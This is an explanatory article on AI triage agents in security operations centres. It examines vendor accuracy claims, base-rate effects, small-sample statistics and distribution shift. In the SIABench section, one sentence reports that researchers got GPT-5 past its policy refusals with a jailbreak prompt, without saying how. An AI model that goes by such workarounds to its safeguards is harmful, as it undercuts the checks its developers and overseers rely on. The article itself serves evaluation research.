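# AI security agents in deployment: why vendor benchmark accuracy may not transfer, and how performance can be verified

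## What AI security agents do and what an accuracy figure claims

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, with its tools, that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Much of its work begins with alerts, which are notices triggered when recorded activity matches a detection rule or a statistical model. Most alerts concern something harmless, but someone still has to decide whether to close each one as harmless or escalate it to a human analyst for further investigation. Practitioners call this first decision triage.

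Many companies now sell software that makes this decision. A security agent, which the industry calls an "AI SOC agent", is a language model that uses tools to gather evidence about an alert and then reaches a verdict. In some products, it also acts on the verdict. Vendors often cite an accuracy figure for the product. Buyers can rarely check that figure, and even an honestly reported figure may predict little about how the agent will perform on their own alerts.

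### One alert, from rule to verdict

John Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, divides the work of a security operations centre (SOC) into five stages: collecting data, detecting threats, triaging alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to real threats. A typical alert might begin with an accountant in Leeds who has never logged in from outside Britain. At three one morning, someone logs in to her account from Brazil, and the login service records it in its log. A rule compares the country of the login with her history, finds that it is new and adds an alert to the queue.

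The agent now looks things up in several systems, much as a human analyst would. *Agentic SOC explained*, from the security vendor Vectra AI, describes a loop in which the agent adds context to the alert (who the user is, which machine, what others know about the network address), forms a hypothesis about what happened, runs queries to test it, and revises it until the findings stop changing. For the accountant, the agent would check whether the login passed the second authentication step, whether she has used this laptop before, whether her calendar shows a trip, and what the account did in the ten minutes afterwards. A familiar laptop and a booked holiday point to closing the alert. If the device is unknown and the login is followed by a new rule that forwards her mail to an outside address, the evidence points to a stolen account, and the agent should escalate. The main difference from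 older automation, which runs the same script every time, is that the agent chooses each query based on what the last one returned.

The innocent explanation is often a fact specific to one organization. Exaforce, another vendor, describes a real case in its Help Net Security article, *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*. Its product traced suspicious activity on a customer's cloud account to a residential internet address, which turned out to belong to a workspace that the customer's employees shared. An agent with no way to learn about the workspace would have had only a strange address to go on.

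More is at stake when the agent may also act, for example by disabling the accountant's account or isolating her computer from the network. Acting on a correct verdict cuts off an intruder within seconds, without waiting for an analyst to reach the alert. But a wrong verdict stops her from working, and if the isolated machine is a payments server, the whole firm is affected. Chase Theodos, a threat detection engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven’t reached*, doubts that current products are reliable enough for this. "AI struggles to reliably distinguish malicious behavior from legitimate but unusual activity," he argues, and a login from a holiday is legitimate but unusual. According to Vectra AI, in most real deployments a person reviews or approves the agent's decision before any action is taken.

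Closing an alert is also an action, though it is easy to overlook because nothing visibly happens. Once the agent closes an alert, others may never open it, so a product that "only does triage" can hold a good deal of authority.

### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

To score a verdict, a tester needs something to compare it with. The reference label is the answer that the tester treats as correct, whoever supplied it. With two possible labels and two possible decisions there are four outcomes. Write TP (true positives) for attack-related alerts that the agent escalates, FN (false negatives) for attack-related alerts that it closes, FP (false positives) for harmless alerts that it escalates, and TN (true negatives) for harmless alerts that it closes. Then:

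- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN), the share of all verdicts that match the reference label
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of attack-related alerts that the agent escalates
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of harmless alerts that it closes
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of escalated alerts that are attack-related

The false-negative rate, or share of attacks missed, is one minus recall.

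Suppose two agents each judge the same 200 alerts, of which 40 are attack-related and 160 harmless. (The numbers are invented, and the share of attacks is far higher than a real SOC would see; when attacks are rare, accuracy becomes a worse guide still.)

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-related alerts escalated, of 40 | 30 | 38 |
| Harmless alerts closed, of 160 | 144 | 136 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 87% |
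| Recall | 75% | 95% |
| Specificity | 90% | 85% |
| Precision | 65% | 61% |

Two vendors could both report 87% accuracy for agents that make different errors. For example, Agent A might dismiss ten real attacks as harmless, while Agent B dismisses only two but raises eight more false alarms than Agent A. Most security teams would readily choose Agent B, but the accuracy figures don't show this difference because a missed intrusion and a false alarm that wastes half an hour each count as one error.

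Some developers publish recall and specificity separately. Researchers at one cloud provider tested their own agent on SIR-Bench, a set of 794 test cases they built from 129 incident patterns, and it achieved 97.1% recall and 73.4% specificity, according to Vectra AI. This was a self-evaluation of one agent on one type of log, but the separate figures show that the agent misjudged harmless alerts at a much higher rate than attacks.

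### Taking one published claim apart

CrowdStrike, one of the larger security companies, sells a triage agent called Charlotte AI Detection Triage. In a press release of 13 February 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) announced that the product triages detections "with over 98% accuracy". A footnote defines accuracy as how often Charlotte AI's decisions match those of Falcon Complete, CrowdStrike's own team of analysts, who handle alerts for customers. In its launch post of the same day, CrowdStrike (2025) calls the number an "agreement rate", which is arguably the better name.

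The reference labels therefore came from the vendor's staff, which is reasonable because they triage alerts for a living, and CrowdStrike deserves some credit for publishing the definition. According to the same post, CrowdStrike trained the product on millions of triage decisions from its work with that team. A high agreement rate is then evidence that the software reproduces the team's judgement, but not that the judgement was right, because a model can inherit the blind spots of the analysts it imitates. CrowdStrike does not state whether it kept the test alerts separate from the training data, which is the first thing a machine-learning reviewer would ask.

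The meaning of the 98% figure also depends on which alerts were tested. The launch post describes triage of endpoint detections, which are alerts from software on individual computers. A later data sheet, CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI*, extends triage to identity and cloud detections but repeats the 98% figure with the same footnote. The product page, CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, limits the feature to first-party detections, those raised by CrowdStrike's own products. The accountant's login could fall inside or outside the claim depending on whose software raised the alert, and a buyer cannot tell whether the test behind the 98% figure included any login alerts.

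None of these documents gives the number of alerts in the test or the number that were attacks. Without the number of attacks, nobody can calculate recall or specificity from the headline figure. Recall is also unreliable when a test contains few attacks. Help Net Security relays a Reddit practitioner's account of running a language model on 348 known false positives and one synthetic attack. The model scored 71% accuracy and missed the attack. The test is nearly worthless as a measure of recall, because with one attack the result can only be 0% or 100%. A vendor's test could have a similar weakness, and a buyer would not know without seeing the number of attacks.

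The "over 98%" triage figure dates from February 2025. In September 2026, CrowdStrike announced a rebuilt investigation layer that runs several Charlotte AI agents at once, as SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike gives AI agents an identity provider* (2026) reported. CrowdStrike's product page advertises the new agents and still lists the same figure for triage. CrowdStrike may have left the triage component unchanged, or repeated the test and got the same result. The page gives no test date, so an outsider cannot tell whether the figure still applies.

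Finally, an accuracy figure depends on the conditions of the test, including whether the agent worked on live alerts or a selected archive, what data it could query, and which verdicts counted. Charlotte AI returns a confidence score with each verdict, and accuracy over every alert would mean something quite different from accuracy over only the alerts on which the software was confident. CrowdStrike does not specify which it measured. Theodos's complaint about vendor demonstrations also concerns test conditions. He told Help Net Security that products do well when the data are complete and the attack follows a straight path, and that many live incidents meet neither condition.

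A second number in the same release helps to show the scale of what remains unknown. CrowdStrike puts the saving at more than 40 hours of work a week on average, and calculates it by multiplying the number of alerts triaged by five minutes each. Forty hours at five minutes an alert is 480 alerts. If the 98% held at such a customer, the agent and the expert analysts would disagree on up to ten alerts a week. Ten needless escalations would be a triviality, and ten closed intrusions a catastrophe. (The formula also makes no deduction for time that people spend checking the agent's work, so the 40 hours is best read as an upper limit.)

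The claim may still be true, but it describes agreement with one team on a set of alerts that outsiders cannot inspect, and readers will tend to take it for a claim about catching attacks. A buyer could test a more specific claim, such as this invented one: release 4.2 of the agent judged all 6,000 identity alerts that three named hospitals received in May; it escalated 52 of the 60 that outside investigators had found to be attack-related, and closed 5,100 of the other 5,940. These numbers look less impressive than 98%, but they give the recall (87%) and the specificity (86%), and a fourth hospital could try to repeat them.

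Verifiable autonomy means giving an agent authority to close alerts or take action based on evidence that someone other than its vendor can check. Trust on faith means giving it that authority based on the vendor's word. The difference depends on what the buyer has seen, not on how good the agent is, so the same product can fall into either category.

### How far organisations have gone

Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, and Oliver Rochford, co-founder of the company Aunoo AI, examined the gap between marketing and use in a 2026 report. They drew on more than 30 vendor briefings, public comments by practitioners, and interviews with security chiefs and engineers who run these tools. Neither is disinterested, since Google sells security products and Rochford co-wrote a buyer's guide with an agent vendor, Prophet Security (Rochford and Bhajanka, in *The Hype-Free CISO's Guide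 to Testing an AI SOC Solution*). But their findings are somewhat more credible because they go against their own industry's interests.

According to Help Net Security's summary of the report, most deployments are narrow. Teams use AI to add context to alerts, summarise investigations and draft reports, while people make the decisions. Chuvakin and Rochford describe a "pilot purgatory" in which a successful trial leads to a small production deployment that never expands into higher-stakes work. Several engineering teams told them that a general-purpose model with access to internal documents did better than vendor products without that context, which fits the shared workspace story above.

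Vendors tend to explain slow uptake by saying that buyers are not ready. The report rejects this explanation and blames immature products. The adoption record alone probably cannot settle the argument, because a cautious buyer offered a good product and a sensible buyer offered a bad one would behave in much the same way. Settling it would take claims that can be proved wrong, which is what Chuvakin asks for. He points out that "50% faster investigations" could mean almost anything, whereas a buyer can hold a vendor to a seven-minute average time to verdict on account hijacks in Amazon's cloud. That figure measures only speed, and a fast verdict can be wrong, so the vendor would also need to make an equally specific claim about missed attacks.

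The research firm Gartner publishes the Hype Cycle, a chart of how expectations for a technology rise and fall. In June 2026 it placed AI SOC agents at the Peak of Inflated Expectations, with 1% to 5% market penetration, according to the vendor Dropzone AI's commentary, *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026). Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2026* (2026) defines that phase as one in which usage grows but hype still exceeds proof. Sources disagree on where Gartner placed these agents in 2025. Help Net Security and Dropzone AI report the earlier Innovation Trigger phase, while two other vendors, 7AI and Cynet (*Gartner® Hype Cycle™ 2025*), report that they were already at the peak. The 2025 penetration estimate was also 1% to 5%.

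Gartner also forecasts that 70% of large SOCs will pilot agents by 2028 "but only 15% will achieve measurable improvements without structured evaluation". Prophet Security quotes this forecast in its own article, Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026), but the headline says only 15% will see results. It omits "without structured evaluation", although Gartner evidently expects evaluation to change the outcome. Gartner (2026) separately forecasts that organisations that deploy AI effectively in their SOCs will cut the incidents that need human handling by 30% by 2028.

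Surveys give much higher adoption figures, mostly because their questions are broader. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which had sponsors, found that 79% of SOCs use some AI or machine-learning tool, but only 36% have built one into a defined workflow. In a survey by the vendor Torq, 94% use AI somewhere in the SOC and 35% use it for triage. Reported satisfaction also depends on the question, and possibly on who asks it. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026), based on a survey the vendor commissioned, reports that 97% of 500 professionals see positive outcomes. In the SANS Institute's survey of 536 practitioners, covered in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. These findings are compatible, since the same team could see positive outcomes from AI and still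 find significant shortcomings in it.

The vendors' best argument is that agents can investigate alerts that nobody reads. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) presents Prophet Security's survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, which found that the average organisation leaves about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated. Sixty percent of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material, and 34% said this had happened three or more times in a year. Even a mediocre agent would help here, because if it caught three in four of the attacks among these alerts, it would be catching attacks that people would have missed. The argument is sound, but only for unread alerts. Where an agent takes over alerts that analysts used to read, it should be compared with the analysts.

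Some users report gains, mostly in speed and cost. In the Prophet Security survey, 72% of teams already running AI said it had cut investigation time by a quarter or more. Exaforce claims a 95% cut in average investigation time for the customer with the shared workspace. Chuvakin and Rochford's case studies carry more weight because no vendor chose them for an advertisement. In one, a lone security practitioner at an American conservation charity got deeper investigations for about half the price of the previous human service. Figures for attacks caught or missed in live use are much harder to find.

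Buyers check AI verdicts in different ways. Among AI users in Kohgadai's survey, 57% have a person review every verdict before closure, 40% have senior analysts check a sample, and 32% test verdicts against labelled datasets or simulated attacks. Nineteen percent rely on the vendor's accuracy figures, and 5% have no formal process. The categories overlap, so some of the 19% presumably use other checks too. Only 30% of users said the AI's verdicts match an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time. CrowdStrike's figure is 98%, but the survey collected impressions of many products rather than measuring one.

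## How the rarity of attacks changes what accuracy means

Agents A and B, in the example above, faced one attack in every five alerts. Real queues hold far fewer. Suppose that a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, that 10 of them are attack-related, and that its agent has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 95%. (These numbers are invented too.)

On an average day, the agent escalates 9.5 of the 10 attack-related alerts and 499.5 (5%) of the 9,990 harmless ones. Analysts therefore receive about 509 alerts, and only about 1.9% of them concern an attack, which is the agent's precision. A vendor could truthfully advertise this agent as 95% accurate, even though about 98 of every 100 alerts it escalates would be harmless.

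If 10 of 10,000 alerts are attacks, a program that closes every alert without analyzing it is right 9,990 times, an accuracy of 99.9%, but misses every attack.

### Precision by Bayes' rule

Write p for the share of alerts that are attack-related, r for recall and s for specificity. Out of all alerts, a fraction p × r are attack-related and escalated, and a fraction (1 − p) × (1 − s) are harmless and escalated anyway. Precision is the attack-related part of that total:

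precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − s))

This is Bayes' rule, which links the chance of an escalation given an attack (recall) to the chance of an attack given an escalation (precision). Precision can be far lower than recall when p is small, because even a low error rate on a huge number of harmless alerts can produce more escalations than all the attacks do.

In the same notation, accuracy is p × r + (1 − p) × s. When p is one in a thousand, the recall term is close to zero and accuracy nearly equals specificity. If the agent in the example kept its specificity but missed all ten attacks every day, its accuracy would fall only from 95.0% to 94.9%.

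| Attack-related share of alerts | Agent's accuracy | Agent's precision | Accuracy of closing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 68% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 16% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1.9% | 99.9% |

Every row of the table describes the same agent, with the same recall and specificity. This is a favorable assumption, since both can change with the kinds of alert. If a vendor reports 95% precision on a balanced test set, that figure is correct for the test set, but a buyer with one attack per thousand alerts will see 1.9% precision.

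An agent with a precision of 1.9% can still be useful. About one in 54 escalated alerts is attack-related, compared with one in 1,000 in the whole queue. Analysts read 509 alerts a day instead of 10,000 and still see nearly all the attacks. At five minutes per alert, the figure CrowdStrike uses in its own estimates, this takes 42 hours a day instead of 833. But that is still more work than five analysts can do in eight-hour shifts, and almost all of it is spent on harmless activity. For half the escalations to be attack-related, the agent would need a specificity of 99.9%, meaning it wrongly escalates only about one in 1,000 harmless alerts. The agent tested on SIR-Bench, with a specificity of 73.4%, would escalate nearly 2,700 alerts a day from this queue.

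### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detectors

The argument predates language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999; journal version 2000) applied it to the programs that raise the alarms. The base-rate fallacy means judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. Axelsson gives the example of a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

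Axelsson imagined a small computer site with a few dozen users and a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, so 20 of the million records would show signs of an intrusion. If two-thirds of a detector's alarms were to be genuine, it could raise a false alarm on at most about one record in 100,000, even if it caught every intrusion. At that false alarm rate, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of genuine alarms from 66% to 58%. He concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness. In the published test results he checked, several systems had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

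He acknowledged that the frequencies were his own assumptions and that he had found no experiments on how many false alarms a security analyst will tolerate. Studies of power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. In his scenario, a site with 100 false alarms a day has a precision of around 2%, and he writes that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

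Axelsson also calculated the probability that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds. It is close to 100% whatever the detection rate, because intrusions are so rare. This matters for triage agents because a vendor may quote the share of closed alerts that turned out to be harmless. In the 10,000-alert queue, that share is 99.995% for the agent with 95% recall and still above 99.9% for an agent that misses nine attacks in ten.

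Recall matters more for a triage agent than Axelsson's conclusion might suggest, because the agent reads alerts, whereas his detectors read raw logs. An intrusion that his detectors missed was one that nobody had noticed. An alert means that a detection rule has already flagged the activity, so an agent that closes an attack-related alert discards a detection the organisation had already made.

### The same models on two mixes of alerts

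*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on two sets of alerts with different shares of attacks. The researchers, at Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, built a benchmark called SIABench, which mostly covers longer investigations but also includes alert triage. For the triage part, they split two public collections of recorded network traffic into pieces of about 10,000 packets and ran two free intrusion detectors, Snort and Suricata, on them to generate alerts. They set the correct answer for each alert by matching its addresses, ports and time against the labels that came with the traffic. The model received the alert and the piece of traffic, could run command-line tools on the traffic, and had to classify the alert as a true or false positive.

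One set has 50 attack-related alerts and 50 harmless ones. The other has 5 and 30. Counting a verdict of "true positive" as an escalation, three of the four models did as follows, with a closing-everything row added for comparison:

| | Attacks escalated, of 50 | Harmless closed, of 50 | Accuracy, 100 alerts | Attacks escalated, of 5 | Harmless closed, of 30 | Accuracy, 35 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
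| GPT-5 | 48 | 50 | 98% | 4 | 30 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 46 | 96% | 4 | 27 | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 32 | 75% | 4 | 14 | 51% |
| Closing everything | 0 | 50 | 50% | 0 | 30 | 86% |

On the 35-alert set, all three models caught four of the five attacks, yet their accuracy ranges from 51% to 97% because they differed in how many harmless alerts they judged correctly. Closing every alert as harmless would get 30 of the 35 right, or 86%, which is far above GPT-4o-mini's score and three points below Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The fourth model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, also caught four attacks and got 30 verdicts right, the same total as closing everything. Attacks make up one in seven alerts in this set, which is still a far higher share than one in a thousand.

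These scores are a poor guide to what a product can do in late 2026, because they come from general-purpose models in a plain research agent, and newer models have since replaced them. GPT-5 also refused some of the benchmark's questions as policy violations until the researchers used a jailbreak prompt, which a SOC would not normally do. The mix would affect accuracy in the same way with any model.

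### How much a small test can establish

GPT-5 closed every harmless alert in both sets, but the test is much too small to establish that its specificity is 100%. If it were, GPT-5 would send analysts fewer than ten alerts a day from the 10,000-alert queue, and every one would be an attack.

If an agent wrongly escalates a fraction e of harmless alerts, its chance of handling n of them without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. With 50 alerts and a true error rate of 6%, that chance is a little under 5%, so a perfect score is unlikely but possible. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for surgeons: if a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper 95% limit on its probability is 3/n, as long as n is above 30. For 50 harmless alerts handled without a mistake, the limit is 6%. In the 10,000-alert queue, that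 error rate would mean roughly 600 needless escalations a day. GPT-5's precision there could be anywhere from under 2% to 100%.

Adding the 30 harmless alerts from the other set would lower the limit to just under 4%, but only if both sets were drawn from the same population. They don't appear to be, since GPT-4o-mini closed 64% of the harmless alerts in one set and 47% in the other. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against this kind of pooling and against the error bars most evaluators would use.

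The usual 95% interval around an observed proportion q from n cases is q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT of the title), by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With few cases it breaks down visibly. For four attacks caught out of five, it runs from 45% to 115%. For 50 correct out of 50, it has no width at all, as though the tester had proved perfection. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small tests in which they knew the true score, and found that even with 100 questions the supposed 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is:

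(q + z²/2n ± z × √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed result, where the standard error comes from the candidate rate and not from the observed one. It therefore never runs past 100% and never shrinks to nothing. For four attacks out of five it gives a recall between about 38% and 96%. An agent that misses most attacks could produce that result, and so could an excellent one. For GPT-5's 48 out of 50 it gives 87% to 99%. (For 50 out of 50 it gives a lower limit of 93%, slightly more cautious than the surgeons' rule.)

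*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) makes the same recommendation, also based on simulation, for right-or-wrong scores on 15 to 100 items. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. SIABench's 35-alert set has five attacks, so by that standard nobody should quote a recall figure from it.

The ranking at the top of the 100-alert set is just as uncertain. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on six alerts. Claude was right on two of them, both attacks, and GPT-5 was right on four, all harmless. If each model were equally likely to be right on each of the six, a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time. Chance is not a plausible explanation for GPT-4o-mini's 23-point deficit, however. All these calculations treat the alerts as independent, but SIABench's alerts came from a limited range of recordings.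 A model that misreads one kind of traffic may therefore fail on several alerts, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

Some published tests are much smaller. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a trial of a triage agent on six synthetic alerts. The agent had perfect precision and recall, while a set of fixed rules had a recall of 0.75. The survey takes this as a sign that language models can reduce missed detections. With only six alerts, a recall of 0.75 must mean three attacks out of four, so the agent caught one more attack than the rules did. The 95% Wilson interval for the agent's recall, based on four out of four, extends down to 51%.

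A SOC has plenty of harmless alerts to test on. By the 3/n rule, an agent must handle 3,000 of them without a mistake to show that it wrongly escalates fewer than one in a thousand, and the imaginary SOC receives that many in less than a day. To show that its recall is above 95%, the agent must catch 60 attacks without a miss. The SOC receives that many in six days, but a tester can use them only if someone has already identified which alerts are attacks.

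### Errors that cost different amounts

Agents A and B had the same accuracy because accuracy gives equal weight to closing an alert about a real attack, which may never get a second look, and escalating a harmless alert, which takes an analyst a few minutes to check.

One remedy is to weight errors by the harm they do instead of counting them equally. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) proposed an expected-cost measure of this kind for intrusion detectors. In its simplest form, each needless escalation adds 1 to the total and each closed attack adds w. On SIABench's 100-alert set, GPT-5 closed two attacks and made no needless escalations, for a total of 2w. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed no attacks and made four needless escalations, for a total of 4. Claude therefore has the lower total whenever w is above 2, which reverses the ranking by accuracy, and nearly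 every security team would set w far higher than that.

That calculation belongs to a queue that is half attacks, though, and it changes a great deal when attacks are rare. For a queue of N alerts a day:

daily cost = N × (p × (1 − r) × w + (1 − p) × (1 − s))

Put both models' observed rates into the 10,000-alert queue. GPT-5 would close 0.4 attacks a day and escalate nothing needlessly, while Claude would close no attacks and escalate about 800 harmless alerts. Now Claude is the better choice only if a closed attack costs as much as 2,000 needless escalations. At five minutes each, that is 167 hours, or about a month of one analyst's time. A ransomware intrusion costs far more than that, and a port scan far less. A team could reasonably prefer either model, depending on what its attack-related alerts tend to be. (The sample is too small to pick between these two in any case, and the point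 is how the choice depends on p and w.)

The formula also assumes that each needless escalation does the same harm however many there are, which is false once analysts cannot keep up. If the SOC in the example has time to read only 100 of the 509 alerts its agent escalates each day, and takes them in no particular order, its analysts will see on average fewer than two of the day's ten attacks. The agent's recall is 95%, but the recall of the agent and the analysts together is about 19%. Putting the likeliest attacks first would help, but without such ordering, low specificity leads to missed attacks.

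### What to report alongside accuracy

Researchers often replace accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which gives no credit to an agent that closes every alert. F1 still depends on the proportion of alerts that are attacks, because precision does. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.958 for its agent on 1,247 alerts, with a false-negative rate of 3.1% and 18.4% of alerts escalated. A reader can calculate from these three figures that about 18% of the test alerts were attack-related and that specificity was close to 99%. Those are strong results, but with the same recall and specificity in a queue where one alert in a thousand is an attack, precision would be under 8% and F1 about 0.14.

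A usable claim, like the invented one about three hospitals, gives the counts behind recall and specificity, so readers can calculate the intervals and the share of attacks in the test. It should also give the precision and daily number of escalations to expect at a share of attacks closer to the buyer's own. For SIABench's 100 alerts, such a claim might read, "GPT-5 escalated 48 of 50 attacks (recall 87% to 99%) and closed 50 of 50 harmless alerts (specificity at least 93%). At one attack per thousand alerts, it would escalate anywhere from 10 to about 700 of every 10,000 alerts." A SOC manager could use this to plan staffing, or decide that the test was too small for that purpose.

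The vendor cannot supply the cost of wrongly closing an attack or the share of alerts in the buyer's queue that are attacks. Most buyers will know that share only roughly, because they know it only for the alerts that somebody investigated. To estimate it for the rest, they have to sample closed alerts.

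## How a new environment and the passage of time change performance

The calculations above varied the share of attacks but held recall and specificity fixed, which was a simplification. A vendor measures both rates on alerts from particular organisations in a particular month, and the rates may differ on another organisation's alerts a year later. A difference between the cases in a test and the cases a system handles in use is called distribution shift.

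Here, x is everything the agent can see about an alert, and y is the correct answer (attack-related or harmless). P(x) describes how often each kind of alert occurs. When a hospital moves its email and files to the cloud, it may get fewer malware alerts and more login alerts, although an alert with the same contents is as likely to be an attack as before. P(y | x) is the chance that an alert with particular contents is an attack, and it can differ between firms. A script that connects to forty machines at midnight and changes their settings is routine in a firm whose administrator wrote it, but probably an intrusion in a firm where nobody recognises it.

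Researchers usually call a change in P(x) covariate shift and a change in P(y | x) concept drift. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, cites Shimodaira (2000) on covariate shift and Gama and colleagues (2014) on concept drift. The changed share of attacks in the previous section is label shift, which *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) defines as a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. A buyer can often correct a published figure for label shift with simple arithmetic, but no such correction exists for concept drift.

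### A different mix of alerts

Suppose an agent reaches the right verdict on 98% of malware alerts and 70% of identity alerts, which concern logins and accounts. (These numbers are invented.) If the vendor's test is 80% malware and 20% identity, the agent's accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 70% = 92.4%. For a buyer whose queue is 30% malware and 70% identity, it is 0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 70% = 78.4%. The agent performs the same on each kind of alert, but its overall accuracy is 14 percentage points lower because the buyer has a larger share of identity alerts, on which it is less accurate.

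A buyer who knows both mixes can work this out before signing anything. The method, importance weighting, gives each test alert a weight equal to the frequency of its kind in the buyer's queue divided by its frequency in the test:

w(x) = P_buyer(x) / P_test(x)

Malware alerts get a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and identity alerts get 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. In a test of 1,000 alerts, the agent would be right on 784 of the 800 malware alerts and 140 of the 200 identity alerts. After weighting, these count as 294 and 490 correct alerts, for a total of 784 out of 1,000, or 78.4%.

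Reweighting the test results works because the buyer's alerts are the test's alerts in different proportions. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) gives a short proof for any measure of error. P_buyer(x, y) equals P(y | x) × P_buyer(x), which equals P(y | x) × P_test(x) × w(x), where w(x) is P_buyer(x) / P_test(x). The average error over the buyer's alerts is therefore a weighted average over the test's. The proof assumes that P(y | x) is the same for both, so it fails if the vendor's test and the buyer's organisation differ on that.

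Even when the assumption holds, the buyer needs separate results for each kind of alert and can't reweight a single figure like CrowdStrike's 98%. Reweighting also magnifies the uncertainty from small samples. If the test had only 100 alerts, and the agent was right on 14 of the 20 identity alerts, the Wilson interval for identity alerts would run from 48% to 85%, and the estimate for the buyer would run from roughly 63% to 89%. If the test had no identity alerts, the formula would divide by zero because there would be no identity results to reweight.

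A category like "malware" also contains a mix of easy and hard cases. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mix can matter for classifiers that judge a program by what it does when it runs. These classifiers predate language-model agents. When researchers ran programs in a sandbox (a sealed computer for observing suspicious software), three published methods detected about 95% of malware, with false alarms on 1% of harmless programs.

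On a customer's computer, though, such a classifier runs after blocklists and signatures have dealt with the easy programs, so it receives only the programs they could not classify. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the mix of test programs to reflect this, detection fell from 95% to about 60%. Similarly, if a SOC already closes its most obvious false alarms by rule, a triage agent receives only the ambiguous alerts that remain, and an accuracy figure measured on unfiltered alerts will be too high.

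### The same evidence with a different meaning

Detection fell much further, to about 17%, when the researchers tested the sandbox-trained classifiers on records of programs running on real customers' machines. The records came from a collection of about a million that an anti-malware company had gathered. They are a hard test because the malware in them had got past the company's defences at the time. One reason for the fall is that a lot of malware does very little when it detects that it is in a sandbox. The classifiers had learned to treat a short record as a sign of malware, a rule that worked only in the sandbox.

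Reweighting does not help with this, because giving short records more weight would only count the misleading evidence more heavily. The researchers' remedies raised detection from 17% to 22%. Training on records from real machines raised it to 49%, and adding the remedies raised it to 52%.

The administrator's script shows the same failure in triage. Suppose an agent closes every alert about the script. If IT staff caused 99 of 100 such alerts in the vendor's test, the agent was 99% accurate on them. At a buyer where IT staff don't use the script and intruders cause nine in ten of these alerts, the same verdicts are 10% accurate. Reweighting the vendor's results by how common each kind of alert is at the buyer would not correct this, because it would still use the 99% figure for these alerts.

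*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests reweighting on both kinds of change. The researchers used a model that predicted which customers of a music streaming service would cancel, and estimated its F1 score on new data without knowing who had cancelled. In one experiment, they changed the mix of customers by including more who rarely used the service. Reweighting estimated the score with an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed.

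In another experiment, they simulated a data fault by recording zero activity for a random half of the customers, whatever those customers had really done. Reweighting had an error of 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change. In the old data, customers with zero activity were likely to cancel, so the method gave extra weight to likely cancellers. But many of the new zeros belonged to happy customers whose data had gone missing. When the researchers combined the two changes, reweighting again did worse than assuming no change (0.11 against 0.06).

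Recorded activity fell in both experiments, so the inputs alone did not show which change had occurred. A SOC has the same problem when a data feed breaks. If the calendar system stops sending updates to the agent, "no trip in her calendar" no longer suggests that the accountant is at home, and an innocent holiday login will look like a stolen account. The size of a fault does not reliably predict its effect. Leest and colleagues point out that losing a whole group of columns may do little harm to a model, while a short delay in one important field may do a lot. To measure the effect, someone has to check the agent's verdicts on local alerts against answers they trust.

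Whether the meaning of an alert has changed also depends on what the agent can see. An agent that can read the firm's maintenance log can distinguish a midnight script with a matching log entry from one without, and each of these means much the same thing in most firms. The extra information turns a change of meaning into a change of mix, in which only the frequency of each case differs, and that is a far easier problem.

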